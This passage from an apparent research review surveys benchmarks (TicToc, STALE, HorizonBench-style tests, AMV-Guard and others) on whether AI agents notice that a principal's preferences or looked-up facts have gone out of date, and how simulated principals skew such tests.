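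The November 2026 version has 4,245 questions. For each one, a model reads the user's history, which averages about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and must pick the reply that suits her best from five options. If her preference has changed, one of the wrong options matches her old preference. A model that can't find the relevant conversation should choose this option in about 25% of its errors, since there are four wrong options. A model that finds the old preference but fails to update it will choose this option more often.

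All 25 models in the main test did so, at an average of 29.2%, and all were less accurate when the preference had changed than when it hadn't. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. That is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history, which removed about 91% of the candidate questions.

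The table shows scores on the changed preferences alone, with the full history and with two cheaper ways of choosing what the model reads.

| Model | Full history | Ten turns from a keyword search | Ten latest turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 42.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
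| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 18.0% | 14.1% |

Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A user who mentions a promotion doesn't mention the style of advice she now wants, so a search for advice doesn't find the promotion. An office agent that searched its records for "site A" in July would probably miss the email about the client for the same reason.

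These results are weaker evidence of a failure to update than the consistency across models suggests, because the average gap between changed and unchanged preferences was only 2.7 percentage points and most models did badly on both. A further test better separates failing to update from failing to find the relevant conversations. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers gave two newer models only those conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% on the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points, so both models had often failed to infer the change from the evidence they were given. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-6 Astra answered only about half the questions correctly, so updating wasn't its only difficulty.

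Three annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. For the rest, the event didn't make the new preference clear to them. In the example that opens the paper, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but another new chief executive might still enjoy being questioned. An agent should ask her which she prefers before committing to either style. The benchmark doesn't let models ask, so a model that suspects a change still has to guess the new preference.

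### Do agents notice elapsed time?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents react to the age of information. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from share prices to published regulations. In each conversation, the agent looks something up, and the user later asks a question that depends on it. Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how long the user waits before asking that question.

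At least five people judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judgement was clear. They scored each model by averaging how often it checked again when people thought it should and how often it answered directly when people thought it should. A model that guessed would score 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The improvement was small because most models looked things up more often whether or not a check was needed, so they missed fewer necessary checks but made more needless ones.

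The models looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have been using a conversation's length as a rough substitute for its age. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning less than 4% of the time. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, but had little effect on most of the others. Fine-tuning on some of the scenarios greatly improved the scores of small open models on different scenarios, so the weakness seems correctable.

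The average of the two rates is fairer than plain accuracy, but it still doesn't account for the size of the losses. The selective agent in the earlier example would score 85% and the one that always asks would score 50%, even though always asking is better when an error loses 100 points. TicToc also concerns facts that a tool can look up, and people's sense of how quickly a share price goes out of date may be a poor guide to how quickly a principal's wishes do.

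The models are also old, though *AgentTime* (2026), on agents' estimates of their own running time, still cites the result as evidence that timestamps aren't enough. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Nakayashiki, who tested sixteen, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six short notes and can check the records behind two of them. One note forbids a type of discount, but a later record withdraws the ban.

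In the first run, with six models, agents checked that note about one time in five, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When they saw the new record, they always acted on it. Adding the date of the latest record to every note did not materially change which notes they checked. A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit one of the options worked far better, and in a related scenario it raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points. The agents always used both checks, so the experiment measures which notes they chose to check, not whether they knew when a check was unnecessary.

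### How close other benchmarks come

Several other tests cover part of the problem. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that she has broken her leg. The model then gets three requests: to say whether she still cycles to work, to write a maintenance plan for the bike she supposedly rides every day, and to suggest this week's commute.

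Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 55.2% overall. When the remark concerned the same subject as the old belief, the model recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly. It challenged a request that assumed the old belief was still true only 30% of the time. This matters for the lease, because a principal who says "Send me the paperwork for A" may have forgotten that her reasons for choosing A no longer apply. Testers should include requests that assume the old answer is still right.

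*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) separately scores whether an agent follows the latest preference and whether it lets the old one influence the reply, which catches an agent that tries to satisfy both. Neither test gives credit for asking the user a question.

*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent notices that an answer is out of date. A model is given something a user said earlier and a later situation in which it might matter, and chooses whether to store the statement permanently, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. In the main test of 70 items, all four models were better at recognising when to check a source than when to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only definitions of the four actions, chose correctly in 89% of the cases that called for a check and 50% of those that called for a question. But only 12 items called for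 a question, and the differences for the two Claude models weren't statistically significant. Those 12 items cover unclear or conflicting statements as well as changes, and the model only names an action without sending a question.

Other benchmarks do count questions. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about preferences that will matter only in later tasks, much like the benchmark for Active Preference Acquisition. Eight models scored at least 62 percentage points lower than when they were given the relevant preference, and prompting recovered at most 15.5% of that gap. The preferences never change, however, so an agent has no reason to ask twice. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes questions that only the user can answer from those the agent could have answered using the user's history. Adding a stage for questions raised the success rate but also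 led to more needless questions. Gulati and colleagues mention HiL-Bench, which penalises both asking too much and failing to ask for help.

None of these tests scores an agent's decision to ask its principal again, before making a commitment, about something she has already answered. The tests with changing preferences measure recall and updating, while those that score questions mostly concern missing information. In AMV-Guard's test, an agent must choose whether to check old information when acting on it could do harm, but the information consists of facts such as contact details and phone settings. On its main benchmark, AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions based on outdated information, with about a third less checking than a version that couldn't adapt its checks as results came in. However, it went ahead with an action in only 44% of cases. Testers could adapt the test's scoring by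 replacing the facts with wishes and the lookups with questions to the principal.

### Simulated principals and scripted changes

Most of these tests use a language model or a script in place of a person. Testers then know exactly when the principal's wishes changed, but the simulated principal may state those wishes incorrectly. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different users, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Agents scored 0.14 on average in runs with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in the other runs.

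If 9% of the simulated principal's replies are wrong, the agent that always asks could fall from first place to last. If it follows every reply, it signs for the wrong site 90 times in 1,000. It loses 100 points for each mistake and 2,000 for the questions, or 11,000 in total, compared with 10,700 for never asking. The selective agent relies on far fewer replies and loses about 4,060. The testers would conclude that always asking is the worst policy, even though the simulated principal caused the errors. They should first ask the simulated principal for its wish many times and compare its replies with the wish it was assigned.

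A perfectly reliable scripted principal makes asking look better than it would be with a person, because the script answers at once, never gets tired and never says "yes" out of habit. Testers can add response noise, delays and a tendency to repeat old answers, but the results then depend on how much of each they add, so they should report how the agents rank across a range of amounts.

Scripted changes are also simpler than real ones. In *HorizonBench*, each change follows an event that the user mentions. A real principal may change her mind gradually or without a reason she can identify, or may mention an event that doesn't affect what she wants. An agent trained on such scripts could learn to ask after every promotion or house move, but never because an answer is old. A fair test needs to include changes that no event triggered, as well as events that leave the principal's instructions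 unchanged, in realistic proportions. Nobody has measured those proportions for instructions to AI agents.

Testers could make that measurement on real commitments. Shortly before each one, a colleague of the principal asks her what she wants, without showing her the old answer, and withholds her reply from the agent until it has asked or tried to sign. The colleague then stops any signature for the wrong site, so the test does no harm. If the reply differs from the January answer, the colleague asks her again, since many such differences are misreports. The drawback is that testers need about 930 commitments to observe 100 changes if 10.7% of wishes have changed. A firm could instead use fewer real cases to estimate how often wishes change, and simulated pairs to measure how often the agent misses a change.
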